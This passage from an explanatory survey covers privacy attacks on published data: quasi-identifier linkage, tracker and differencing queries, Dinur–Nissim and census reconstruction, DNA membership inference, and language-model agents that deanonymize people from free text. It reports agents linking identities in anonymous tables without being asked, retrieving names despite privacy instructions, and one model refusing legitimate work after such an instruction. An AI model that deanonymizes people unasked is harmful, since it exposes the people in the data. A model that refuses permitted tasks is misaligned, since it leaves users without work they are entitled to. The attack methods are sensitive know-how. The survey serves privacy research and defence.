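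One of the two matched records contained ratings that suggested the person's politics and possibly their religion, neither of which their public IMDb ratings revealed. The attacker needed only harmless facts to match the record, so a publisher cannot easily protect people by coarsening only the entries that look sensitive.

### Blurring location

Phone location records have the same structure as film ratings, with places and times instead of titles and dates. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people, with times given to the hour and locations to the nearest phone mast. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of people.

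They then coarsened the data in space and time, and found that uniqueness falls approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If this means that uniqueness is simply proportional to that power, making the data c times coarser multiplies it by

c^(−1/10)

Coarsening the data tenfold multiplies the share of people who are unique by 0.79, which would reduce it from 95% to about 75%. Coarsening it a thousandfold multiplies the share by 0.50, so about 48% of people would still be unique. The second figure is a rough guide at best, because the relation is a fit to the data and must eventually break down. A record showing only that someone was in the country at some point in the year is the same for everybody.

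Coarsening reduces uniqueness much more for birth dates than for location records. Removing the day of birth makes a date about 30 times coarser, and in Golle's figures it cut uniqueness from 63% to 4%. By the power law, making location records 30 times coarser would cut uniqueness only from 95% to about 68%. The difference is probably due to how much spare information the attacker has. Three demographic fields contain barely enough to single someone out, so losing five bits ruins the attack. A few points from a location trace contain much more than enough, and the attacker can often add another point if the first four no longer suffice.

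Having more people in the dataset doesn't help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* measured uniqueness in three months of phone records. Three known points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. With two points, the share in the larger dataset was 69%, so dataset size matters more when the attacker knows less.

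Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, present a model that predicts this kind of decline. Researchers can fit its two parameters to a small test, then estimate how often a method will pick the right person from a much larger population. A method that works on a thousand volunteers may fail on a whole country, and the model helps researchers tell which methods will.

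### Being unique and being found

An attacker can put a name to a unique record only by matching it to a source that contains names. Sweeney made this point about her own estimates, and defenders of de-identification rely on it heavily. The attacker needs an outside list that includes the target and shares enough fields with the coarse data, and the values in those fields have to agree.

A later test by Sweeney's team shows how large the gap between the two steps can be. The Personal Genome Project publishes the DNA and health information of volunteers, many of whom also gave their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed, about 579 had provided all three fields, and Sweeney named 241 of those, or 42%. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her lab, puts the accuracy of those names at 84–97%.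 The project confirmed the higher figure, counting nicknames as correct. A success rate of about 40% is far below the 87% in Sweeney's census estimate, but it still leaves the volunteers at considerable risk of being identified.

The best-known evidence for the defence is a review by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. The review found 14 published attacks, which re-identified about 26% of records on average, and about 34% in the attacks on health data. But most of these attacks were small, and only two used data de-identified to an existing standard. The one of those two that involved health records re-identified 0.013% of them. This fits the bit count, since an attacker who has only a birth year, a sex and a three-digit ZIP code usually faces hundreds or thousands of candidates.

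One successful defence is weak evidence for a general rule, and the review concluded that the published attacks weren't enough to determine how well de-identification works. Attackers who succeed also have little reason to publish. Still, the review gives good reason not to treat the 26% as the risk for carefully coarsened data.

Publishers often release only a sample of their records, as Netflix did, and argue that an apparent match might belong to someone outside the sample. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) countered this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Their statistical model uses a sample to estimate how common each combination of attributes is in the whole population, and so how likely a match is to be correct. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98%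 of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete.

This estimate is consistent with the 0.013% figure because it assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes accurately, while the health records in El Emam's review had been reduced to a few coarse ones. The two figures suggest that coarsening works when it leaves few attributes and the attacker's outside information is limited to those. Neither condition is likely to hold for long histories of a person's behaviour, or for an attacker who can search widely for more clues.

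European regulators have recently applied a stricter test than the rate of successful attacks. In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, a health-data company, €7 million over a database covering about one million patients of 800 general practitioners. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), IQVIA had claimed the data were anonymous. The authority found that each patient had a persistent identifier, which let the company follow individuals over time. Together with birth year, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions, the identifier made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, which was a failure to remove names rather than a failure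 of coarsening.

Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA had assessed the re-identification risk using k-anonymity and cited a final value of 3, which it considered low. The authority replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. It also held that the ability to re-identify patients was enough, whether or not the company ever intended to use it. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

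The birth years in IQVIA's database were already coarse, so much of the privacy risk came from the persistent identifier, which joined years of prescriptions and diagnoses into one long record. A hospital preparing data for an AI system could replace the identifier with a new one at each visit. The system would then receive many short records, which are harder to link, but it could no longer study how a patient's illness develops.

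## Solving for individual values from published totals

Published totals can expose individual values even without the second source containing names that an attacker needs to link records. Each total is an equation about the values behind it, and enough overlapping totals may leave only one solution.

### Differencing and trackers

Suppose a company has a payroll database that returns only totals. The company's 48 engineers earn a total of €2,976,000 a year, and the 47 hired before this year earn €2,881,000. Neither total reveals anyone's salary on its own, but subtracting one from the other gives the newest engineer's salary, €95,000. Privacy researchers call this differencing.

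The usual defence is to refuse questions about small groups. That blocks a direct question about engineers hired this year, but not these two questions, because both groups are large. The database would also have to refuse questions about very large groups, or anyone could ask about the whole staff and then about everyone except one person.

Jan Schlörer described a way around both limits in 1975, and Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz generalised it in *The Tracker* (1979). The attacker picks a medium-sized group, called the tracker, and uses it to pad out the forbidden question.

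Suppose the company has 100 staff and the database rejects requests for totals on groups of fewer than 10 or more than 90 people. Grace, the only lawyer, works in the Lyon office with 44 others. The attacker requests four totals, all of which are allowed.

| Group | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and everyone in Lyon | 45 | €2,700,000 |
| Lawyers and everyone outside Lyon | 56 | €3,381,000 |
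| Everyone in Lyon | 45 | €2,700,000 |
| Everyone outside Lyon | 55 | €3,300,000 |

The two groups that mention lawyers count Grace twice and everybody else once. The other two count everybody once. Subtracting one pair from the other leaves Grace's salary:

(2,700,000 + 3,381,000) − (2,700,000 + 3,300,000) = 81,000

If n is the number of people in the database and k is the minimum group size, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can serve as a tracker against any group that is too small to ask about. Here that means any group of 20 to 80 people. To rule out these trackers, the company would have to refuse questions about groups of fewer than 26, which would make the database almost useless to a firm of 100. Denning and her co-authors also found variants that work against somewhat higher minimums.

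An AI agent whose database tool returns only counts and totals is in the same position as this attacker, and a minimum group size would hardly slow it down.

### Coarse totals that overlap

Trackers don't work when the publisher chooses the tables in advance, because nobody can ask for a new total. The published totals can still be enough to solve for the individual values. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. A headcount for "breweries in North Bend" would reveal one firm's confidential figure, so the statistics office publishes only coarser totals, by town and by trade. With invented headcounts, the result might look like this.

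| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | a | b | 50 |
| South Bend | c | d | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 85 |

These totals do not determine the four individual values. The solution a = 35, b = 15, c = 25, d = 10 fits, but so does a = 36, b = 14, c = 24, d = 11. The four totals give only three independent equations, because the last total follows from the others.

In Dwork's example, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose the office also publishes a total for publicly owned firms, a + d = 45. Then

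(a + c) + (a + d) − (c + d) = 2a = 60 + 45 − 35 = 70

so a = 35, and the other three headcounts follow. Every total covers two firms, and the office has added no column that names anyone. A reviewer checking each total separately would approve all five.

### How much error protects a total

So far the totals have been exact. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that rounding them doesn't protect individual values if the errors are small and the attacker can ask enough questions.

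They considered a database of n secret bits, d₁ to dₙ, such as whether each of n patients has a certain disease. For any subset S of the patients, the attacker can ask how many have it. The database gives an answer a(S) that may be wrong by up to E:

|a(S) − Σ_{i∈S} dᵢ| ≤ E

Suppose the attacker has an answer for every subset. The attacker then looks for any list of bits c₁ to cₙ that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Dinur and Nissim showed that any such list differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

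To prove it, let S be the set of patients who have the disease in the true database but not in the candidate. The true count for S is |S| and the candidate's count is 0. Both are within E of the same answer a(S), so they are within 2E of each other, and |S| ≤ 2E. By the same argument, at most 2E patients have the disease in the candidate but not in the true database, so the candidate has at most 4E mistakes in total.

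Rounding is an error of this kind. If a hospital with 10,000 patients rounds every count to the nearest 10, then E = 5, and the attacker gets at most 20 patients wrong. For the attacker to get a tenth of the patients wrong, E would have to be at least 250.

Nobody can ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of 10,000 patients, so this version of the attack is theoretical. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only about n(log n)² randomly chosen subsets for n patients. The attacker lets each unknown bit take any value from 0 to 1, uses linear programming, a fast and standard method, to find values that fit all the answers, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, this recovers all but a small fraction of the database.

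The √n comes from the way mistakes cancel. Take a candidate list that is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, half of them in each direction. A random subset includes roughly half of those mistakes, and because they partly cancel, the candidate's count is typically off by about √1,000 / 2 ≈ 16. When the hospital rounds to the nearest 10, the candidate can be consistent with an answer only if its count is within 10 of the true one, which happens a little less than half the time. The chance that it is consistent with the answers to 20,000 random questions is below 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates in total, so almost certainly no list this bad remains. If the hospital's answers were instead off by around √n = 100, a discrepancy of 16 would not rule a candidate out.

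An error of that size is tolerable for large groups. Being off by 100 is a 2% error in a count of 5,000 patients, but it would make a count of 30 useless, so protection mainly reduces accuracy for small groups. This result also prompted the work that led to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can choose random sets of individuals, but most real databases accept only questions about attributes such as age or department. This restriction does not always prevent the attack. Aloni Cohen and Nissim reported in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) that they had used the method successfully against a commercial query system, as part of a bug-bounty programme. Fixed tables are harder to attack because the attacker can use only the totals the publisher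 chose to release.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

In the largest test on fixed tables, the US Census Bureau attacked its own publications. For decades it had applied looser rules to tables than to files of individual records, because it assumed that combining people into totals already hid them. A record file from the 2010 census covered only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables covered everyone and gave figures for areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident.

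In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308,745,538 residents. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, which contained about 5 billion of the census's 150 billion statistics.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents. A table of all residents by age and sex lists one man aged 67–69. A table of white residents lists one man aged 67–69, one woman aged 55–59 and two women aged 70–74. Other tables give the sexes and age bands of the remaining 12 residents, who are all Black, and show that nobody on the block is Hispanic. Only one set of 16 records fits these tables. Someone who knows that a particular man in his late sixties lives there can therefore learn that he reported his race as white.

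A person can solve a block like this by hand. For the whole country, the researchers turned the tables into equations with whole-number unknowns and solved them with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They used the first solution it found for each block or tract (a larger area made up of blocks).

A solution that fits the tables might still be wrong if many others also fit. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argued that there were practically infinitely many solutions, each assigning different identities. Abowd and colleagues responded by using the solver to calculate how much any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one solution existed for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Many solutions exist for the country as a whole, but at most 20.1% of the records in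 any of them could differ from the confidential file behind the tables.

The check uses only public data, so an outside attacker can also run it to find out which records are certain. With 32 sets of tables instead of 34, the number of people whose records were certain fell from 97 million to 82.9 million. The two missing sets contained only counts by race.

Before tabulating, the Bureau had swapped some households between neighbouring areas to protect their privacy, so the file behind the tables differed slightly from the original census responses. Compared with those responses, 91.9% of the reconstructed records were right on all five items when age was in bands, but only 46.6% were when age had to be right to the year. The tables for blocks give most adult ages in bands, which hid many exact ages.

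To put names to the records, the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to data that four commercial firms had sold around 2010. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the person's race and ethnicity were also right. They confirmed 68 million, or 23.9% of the commercial records. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. An attacker who had everyone's name, block, sex and age exactly as the census recorded them would have reached 75.5%.

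### Was it luck?

An earlier version of the experiment produced 179 million confirmed re-identifications on the best data, 58% of the population. According to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, weren't alarmed by the experiment, which they compared to a clinical trial without a control group. They supplied a control by generating random people from national statistics, and found that most of the Bureau's matches would have occurred by chance. Blocks contain many people of common ages, so a made-up 35-year-old woman will often match a real one. Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed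 data were wrong.

Francis's *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a simpler control, which is to guess that each person belongs to the majority race and ethnicity of their block. This works well because American blocks are often very homogeneous. Francis didn't regard it as an attack, because census data are supposed to reveal what most people in a neighbourhood are like.

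Abowd and colleagues objected that Ruggles and Van Riper's count let one common type of record match many people. In Abowd and colleagues' own method, each record could match only once. More importantly, they ran controls like Francis's and found that the critics were right about the overall figures. The table gives the percentage of an attacker's claims about race and ethnicity that were correct. "Stand-outs" are people in the fully determined blocks who were the only person of their sex and age band in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one.

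| Basis for the claim | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, best data | Stand-outs, commercial data | Stand-outs, best data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed record | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Block's majority | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random draw from the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Guessing the majority works about as well as the reconstruction for the population as a whole, and slightly better with commercial data, so the national re-identification rate is poor evidence of a breach. But guessing the majority is nearly always wrong for the stand-outs, while the reconstruction is right 19 times out of 20. With the best data, the attacker made claims about 2.4 million of the roughly 3.4 million stand-outs and was right about 2.3 million.

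The researchers argue that only the second result is a breach, because it depends on the person's own answers. Lincoln County, West Virginia, was 96.7% white in 2020, so anyone can guess that a given resident is white, even if that resident never returned the form. If a stand-out had not returned the form, the tables would have contained no trace of that person for the attacker to find.

General patterns also matter to a developer who wants to limit an AI, because the AI can use a correct guess based on the neighbourhood's majority just as well as an answer it got by solving the equations. By that standard, the critics' controls make coarse tables look less protective, because they show how much an attacker can infer from the block totals without a solver.

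Ruggles's investigator also has less reason to give up than Ruggles suggests. Most records do have the wrong exact year of age, as Ruggles says, but the investigator can use public data to calculate which records are certain in everything except that year.

The experiment has limitations. The Bureau funded and supervised it while defending its new methods in court. The researchers inferred only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know already. They expect the same approach to work for more sensitive answers, such as whether a child is adopted or a household has more occupants than its lease allows, but they didn't test this.

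### The plans for 2030

The Bureau responded to these results by adding differentially private noise to the detailed 2020 tables. It planned to do so again in 2030, according to Dwork, until its parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned random noise in all statistical products. The department's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June. It makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort.

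The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, confirms that the ban extends to household swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau has not yet chosen a method for 2030. It plans to release a trial data product in mid-2027 and use public comments to decide. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order left most decisions open, including which products it covers.

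The Bureau attributes the change to concerns that noise had raised about accuracy and trust. Dwork and her co-signatories attribute the order to political interest, and expect it to make the statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd, who has since left the Bureau, says that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that coarsening would "drastically" reduce their detail.

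Abowd's own research supports that prediction. He and his colleagues applied the 1980 census's suppression rules to the 2010 data and found that the rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw voting districts with equal populations. Even that would not have guaranteed confidentiality, because the rules hid small figures but did not hide the other figures that people could use to recover them by subtraction.

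The Bureau can stop this attack by coarsening its tables enough. Tables for areas of 100,000 people, with a few broad age groups, would leave a solver with an enormous number of very different solutions. Lightly rounding the existing block tables probably wouldn't stop it, because the solver would still have billions of equations, each only slightly looser.

### Finding one person in pooled DNA

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that genetic frequencies averaged over a thousand people can reveal whether a particular person was among them, even though such averages look safer than a table about 16 people. Geneticists at the time routinely published how common each variant was among the patients in a study, for several hundred thousand variable sites in the genome.

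*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026), which tests a related attack on numerical representations of DNA, describes Homer's method as accumulating weak signals across many variants. The attacker needs the target's DNA profile, the published frequencies for the pool, and frequencies for a similar reference population. At each site, the attacker checks whether the target's DNA is closer to the pool or to the reference population. If the target is in the pool, their DNA has shifted its frequencies very slightly towards their own, so over many sites the pool is closer overall.

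The pull at one site is tiny. Take a variant with a frequency of 30% in the population and a pool of 1,000 people. If the target has two copies, their presence raises the pool's expected frequency from 0.3000 to 0.3007, while the chance selection of the other members moves it by about 0.01 either way. But the signal grows in proportion to the number of sites and the noise only in proportion to its square root. With m independent sites and N people in the pool, a good test separates members from non-members by about

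√(m/N)

standard deviations. For 50,000 sites and 1,000 people, that is 7.1, which is far beyond chance. Homer's team could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

Rounding the frequencies to two decimal places barely helps. It adds an error of about 0.003 at each site, much less than the 0.01 already there, and the separation falls only from 7.1 to about 6.8. Rounding to one decimal place adds an error of about 0.03 and reduces the separation to about 2.4. An attacker could still draw a conclusion, but with a real chance of being wrong. Geneticists would also lose most of the differences they use the published frequencies to study.

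The attack reveals only whether a person is in the group, and only to somebody who already has that person's DNA. Membership can still be sensitive, because a person in the patient group of a schizophrenia study presumably has schizophrenia. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such frequencies from its public websites in August 2008 and made researchers apply for access. In November 2018 it reopened summary results from most studies but kept the restrictions for those that the institutions involved considered sensitive. The attack was still possible, but the NIH had come to judge that the risk was small compared with the value of open data.

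### From a score to a genotype

An attacker without the target's DNA might recover some of it from the target's polygenic risk score. To calculate this score, researchers multiply the number of copies a person has of each risk variant for a disease by a weight, then add up the results. They often publish the weights. A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant, so the score gives an equation in which each unknown has only three possible values.

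For example, suppose three variants have weights of 0.137, 0.052 and 0.211. Only one of the 27 possible combinations gives a score of 0.326, namely two copies of the first variant, one of the second and none of the third. If the clinic rounds the score to 0.3, five combinations fit.

A score reported to six decimal places carries about 20 bits, and each variant can take up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to specify. If all the variants' values are equally likely, one score can therefore determine at most about a dozen variants, far fewer than the thousands that many scores use. Several scores that share variants would provide more equations, and knowing which variants are common would also help. There is much less published evidence on real patients' scores than on census tables, so it's hard to say how serious the risk is in practice.

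### Testing every candidate

An attacker who can run a membership test like Homer's on every possible record can also use it to recover data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves a version of this for trained models, which are in a sense summaries of their training data. The attacker starts with a list of candidates, tests whether the model was trained on each one, and keeps those that pass.

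The test must very rarely raise a false alarm. For n training items and a small allowed chance of failure δ, the proof uses n²/δ candidates and a false-alarm rate of around δ²/n². With 1,000 items and δ = 0.01, that means 100 million candidates and about one false alarm in 10 billion tests. If the test also catches 30% of the true items, the attacker recovers about 300 of them and almost certainly no false ones.

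Levi and Dagan let the attacker design the distribution that the training data come from, so the attacker can list the candidates. Nobody can list every paragraph that might be in a language model's training data. The result matters more for details with few possible values, such as a date or a dose. Even there, an attacker would need a test far more reliable than a rough hint that a value was in the training data.

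### Who can run these attacks

Abowd and colleagues, who have published their code, think that an analyst who knows the census tables and can use an optimisation program needs only modest further skill to repeat their reconstruction. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language-model agent can do the whole job unaided, from choosing the tables to working out which records are certain. Having an agent run the existing code would be a weak test, because the researchers have already done the difficult thinking. A better test would give the agent an unfamiliar set of totals, like the five in Dwork's county, without telling it that they have a unique solution.

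## Language-model agents as re-identifiers

Researchers have tested language-model agents far more often on linkage than on reconstruction. Older linkage attacks compared columns, such as the birth dates in two lists or the ratings in two film databases, and an expert had to decide how to compare them. Free text has no columns, but it can still contain identifying details. Someone who writes on a forum that they left Porto to teach at a veterinary college, and that their daughter keeps goal for the under-twelves, has revealed a city, a profession, a type of employer and a child's approximate age. Until recently, a person had to notice those clues and follow them up. A language model can now turn them into quasi-identifiers, search for people who fit, and check the results.

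Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main difference is the price. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. A Chinese-language news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes a December 2026 study by researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, in which an agent matched the findings of a professional investigator at a cost of $16, compared with almost $300 for the investigator. The researchers also compiled longer files on about 140 volunteers, at around $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their whole file rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

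### Extracting, searching and verifying

Lermen and colleagues divide the attack into stages. A model first reads an account's posts and summarizes clues about its owner, such as their job, interests and places they mention. A search program then compares embeddings of these summaries to cut thousands of candidates down to a shortlist. Next, a model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and either picks one or declines to answer. The attacker also ranks the answers by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

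The results depend on recall, which is the share of findable people whom the attacker identifies correctly, and precision, which is the share of the attacker's answers that are right. An attacker who answers only when nearly certain has high precision but low recall.

The researchers needed accounts for which they already knew the right answer, so they built three datasets:

- They matched 987 profiles on the careers site LinkedIn to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, among about 89,000 candidates. The owners had publicly linked the two, and the researchers removed the links and names before the test.
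- They matched what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in the site's largest film forum to what the same people wrote in five smaller ones.
- They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and matched the parts among 10,000 candidates.

The best recall at 90% precision was 68%, compared with nearly zero for the best older method. On the LinkedIn task, the attack achieved 45.1% recall even at 99% precision. Without the verification stage it achieved 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlisted profiles closely. An adapted version of the Netflix attack achieved 0.1%, but it was at a disadvantage because the original was designed for film ratings, and the researchers had to reduce people's careers to 332 yes-or-no attributes to use it.

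Results on the film forums were much weaker, with 8.5% recall at 90% precision. The attacker saw only people's film reviews, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common. Even a model that reads well can't identify someone from a record that contains too little information, which is encouraging for coarsening.

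### Larger crowds and missing targets

Adding candidates makes the attack harder, but only gradually. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, or about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. For the split Reddit histories, they extrapolate to about 35% for a million.

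These figures assume that the target is always among the candidates. Let π be the share of targets who really are, t the share of those whom the attacker identifies correctly, and w the share whom the attacker matches to the wrong person. Let f be the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 50%, w is 2% and f is 1%. If every target is present, precision is 96%. If only one target in 100 is present, precision drops to 33%, because false alarms about absent people outnumber the correct matches.

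An attacker can compensate by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 were present, a version of their attack would still find 9% of those present, at 90% precision. This estimate is fragile because it requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million absent people, and the test included only 5,000. A false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 would reduce the precision to about 4%.

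The researchers also gave an agent free access to the web and edited versions of 338 Hacker News users' profiles. It identified 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. These users had once publicly linked their names to their accounts, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall figures, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for more careful users.

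They ran a more realistic test on interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had released after removing identifying details. From 125 interviews with scientists, they chose 33 in which the scientist discussed past research. They judged that the agent identified nine of these scientists correctly and two wrongly. The nine make up 27% of the scientists they tried to identify and 7% of all those interviewed.

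### Old leaks, new attackers

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix dataset, for which the classical method was designed. They drew 1,000 subscribers and gave each attacker a few of one subscriber's ratings, with half of those ratings changed by one star and the dates shifted by up to 21 days. The agents could write and run code but couldn't search the web, and they had no instructions on how to weigh the evidence. The table shows the percentage of subscribers that each method identified, averaged over three draws. The classical method ran twice, once accepting date differences of up to 14 days and once up to 21.

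| Ratings known | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

With eight ratings, there was little left to improve. With two, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of subscribers, compared with 56.0% for the classical method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. The 60.2% in the next column is a fairer comparison for GPT-5 because it allows for all the noise the researchers added to the dates. Claude's result varied widely between draws, with an error margin of 19 points. Claude often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 broke ties using weak evidence such as how close the dates were.

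The experiment shows that a general-purpose model from 2025 could match a purpose-built attack when given a plain-language description of the task. It doesn't show that agents can identify more people in the full dataset than specialists could in 2008, partly because picking one subscriber out of a pool of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, compared with 19 for the original 480,189.

Ko and colleagues also returned to the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. In ten cases, an agent with web access proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. In one of these, searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and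 particular venues together pointed to one person, though none would have been enough alone.

Ten out of 40 isn't an estimate of the risk to AOL's users, because the researchers chose promising histories from a pool of about 1.6 million. They also had no official list of names to check the answers against. But a correct match is serious, because it attaches a person's name to everything else they searched for, including illnesses, debts and legal disputes.

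### Linking people without being asked

An agent may also identify someone while doing ordinary work. To study this, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. In each test, the agent receives two ten-row tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous people. Exactly one person appears in both. In one version of the task, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In another, the user names a customer and asks the agent to find that person's anonymous record.

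When the question was ordinary, Claude 4.5 still linked the person in 77% of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Each table had ten rows, which makes matching easy, so these figures mostly measure how readily an agent makes a link rather than how hard a link it can make.

The researchers then added an instruction not to identify anyone in anonymous data. The table shows the average share of cases in which the agent linked the person, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it completed the user's task, before and after the instruction.

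| Request and model | Linked, before | Linked, after | Task score, before | Task score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary question, Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary question, o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Find a named person, GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Find a named person, Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
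| Find a named person, o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The instruction nearly eliminated linkage for GPT-5 and Claude, but Claude's task score fell by more than half when the user asked for a named person. Ko and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, where the model also declines legitimate work that involves both tables. The ordinary questions better show how the instruction affects an honest user, because answering them never required identifying anyone. On those questions, the instruction lowered scores by between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

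Because an agent can link tables without being asked, a developer who relies on coarse data can't just check each table separately. A de-identified table may be safe until the agent opens one that contains names for another part of the same job.

### What the web adds to memory

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much of this ability comes from searching and how much from what the model learned in training. They generated 822 fictional interviews based on the public web pages of real people, removed the names, and asked models to identify the people. The five best set-ups each identified 47–48% of them. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights identified 15–28%. When a search result contained the person's name, the agents gave the right answer 91% of the time, so finding the right page was harder than recognising it.

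A language model may be able to identify people who publish a lot from memory alone. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used a language model to match anonymous reviews to other texts by the same people, and did much better than chance among tens of thousands of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify a reviewer without a list of candidates. Given only the text of one review at a time, it named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Its accuracy depended on how much of the reviewer's other writing was in its pretraining data. According to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), the other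 tested models' accuracy ranged from 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Disconnecting a model from the web therefore removes only part of its auxiliary information. Coarsening the text can also help if it removes the details that identify people. Wen and Li tested several methods on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. Masking the names of people, places and organisations reduced average success only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because ordinary phrases, such as a description of a role and a project, still identified the speaker. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones reduced success to 34.2%. Blacking out passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks worked almost as well, at 35.1%, and changed only 2.6% of the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a related approach in which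 a model rewrites the risky passages and checks the new version against a simulated attacker.

A privacy instruction reduced success further, to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the cases in which a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it. Such an instruction limits what an agent reveals but still lets it access much of the information.

### Two studies that found little leakage

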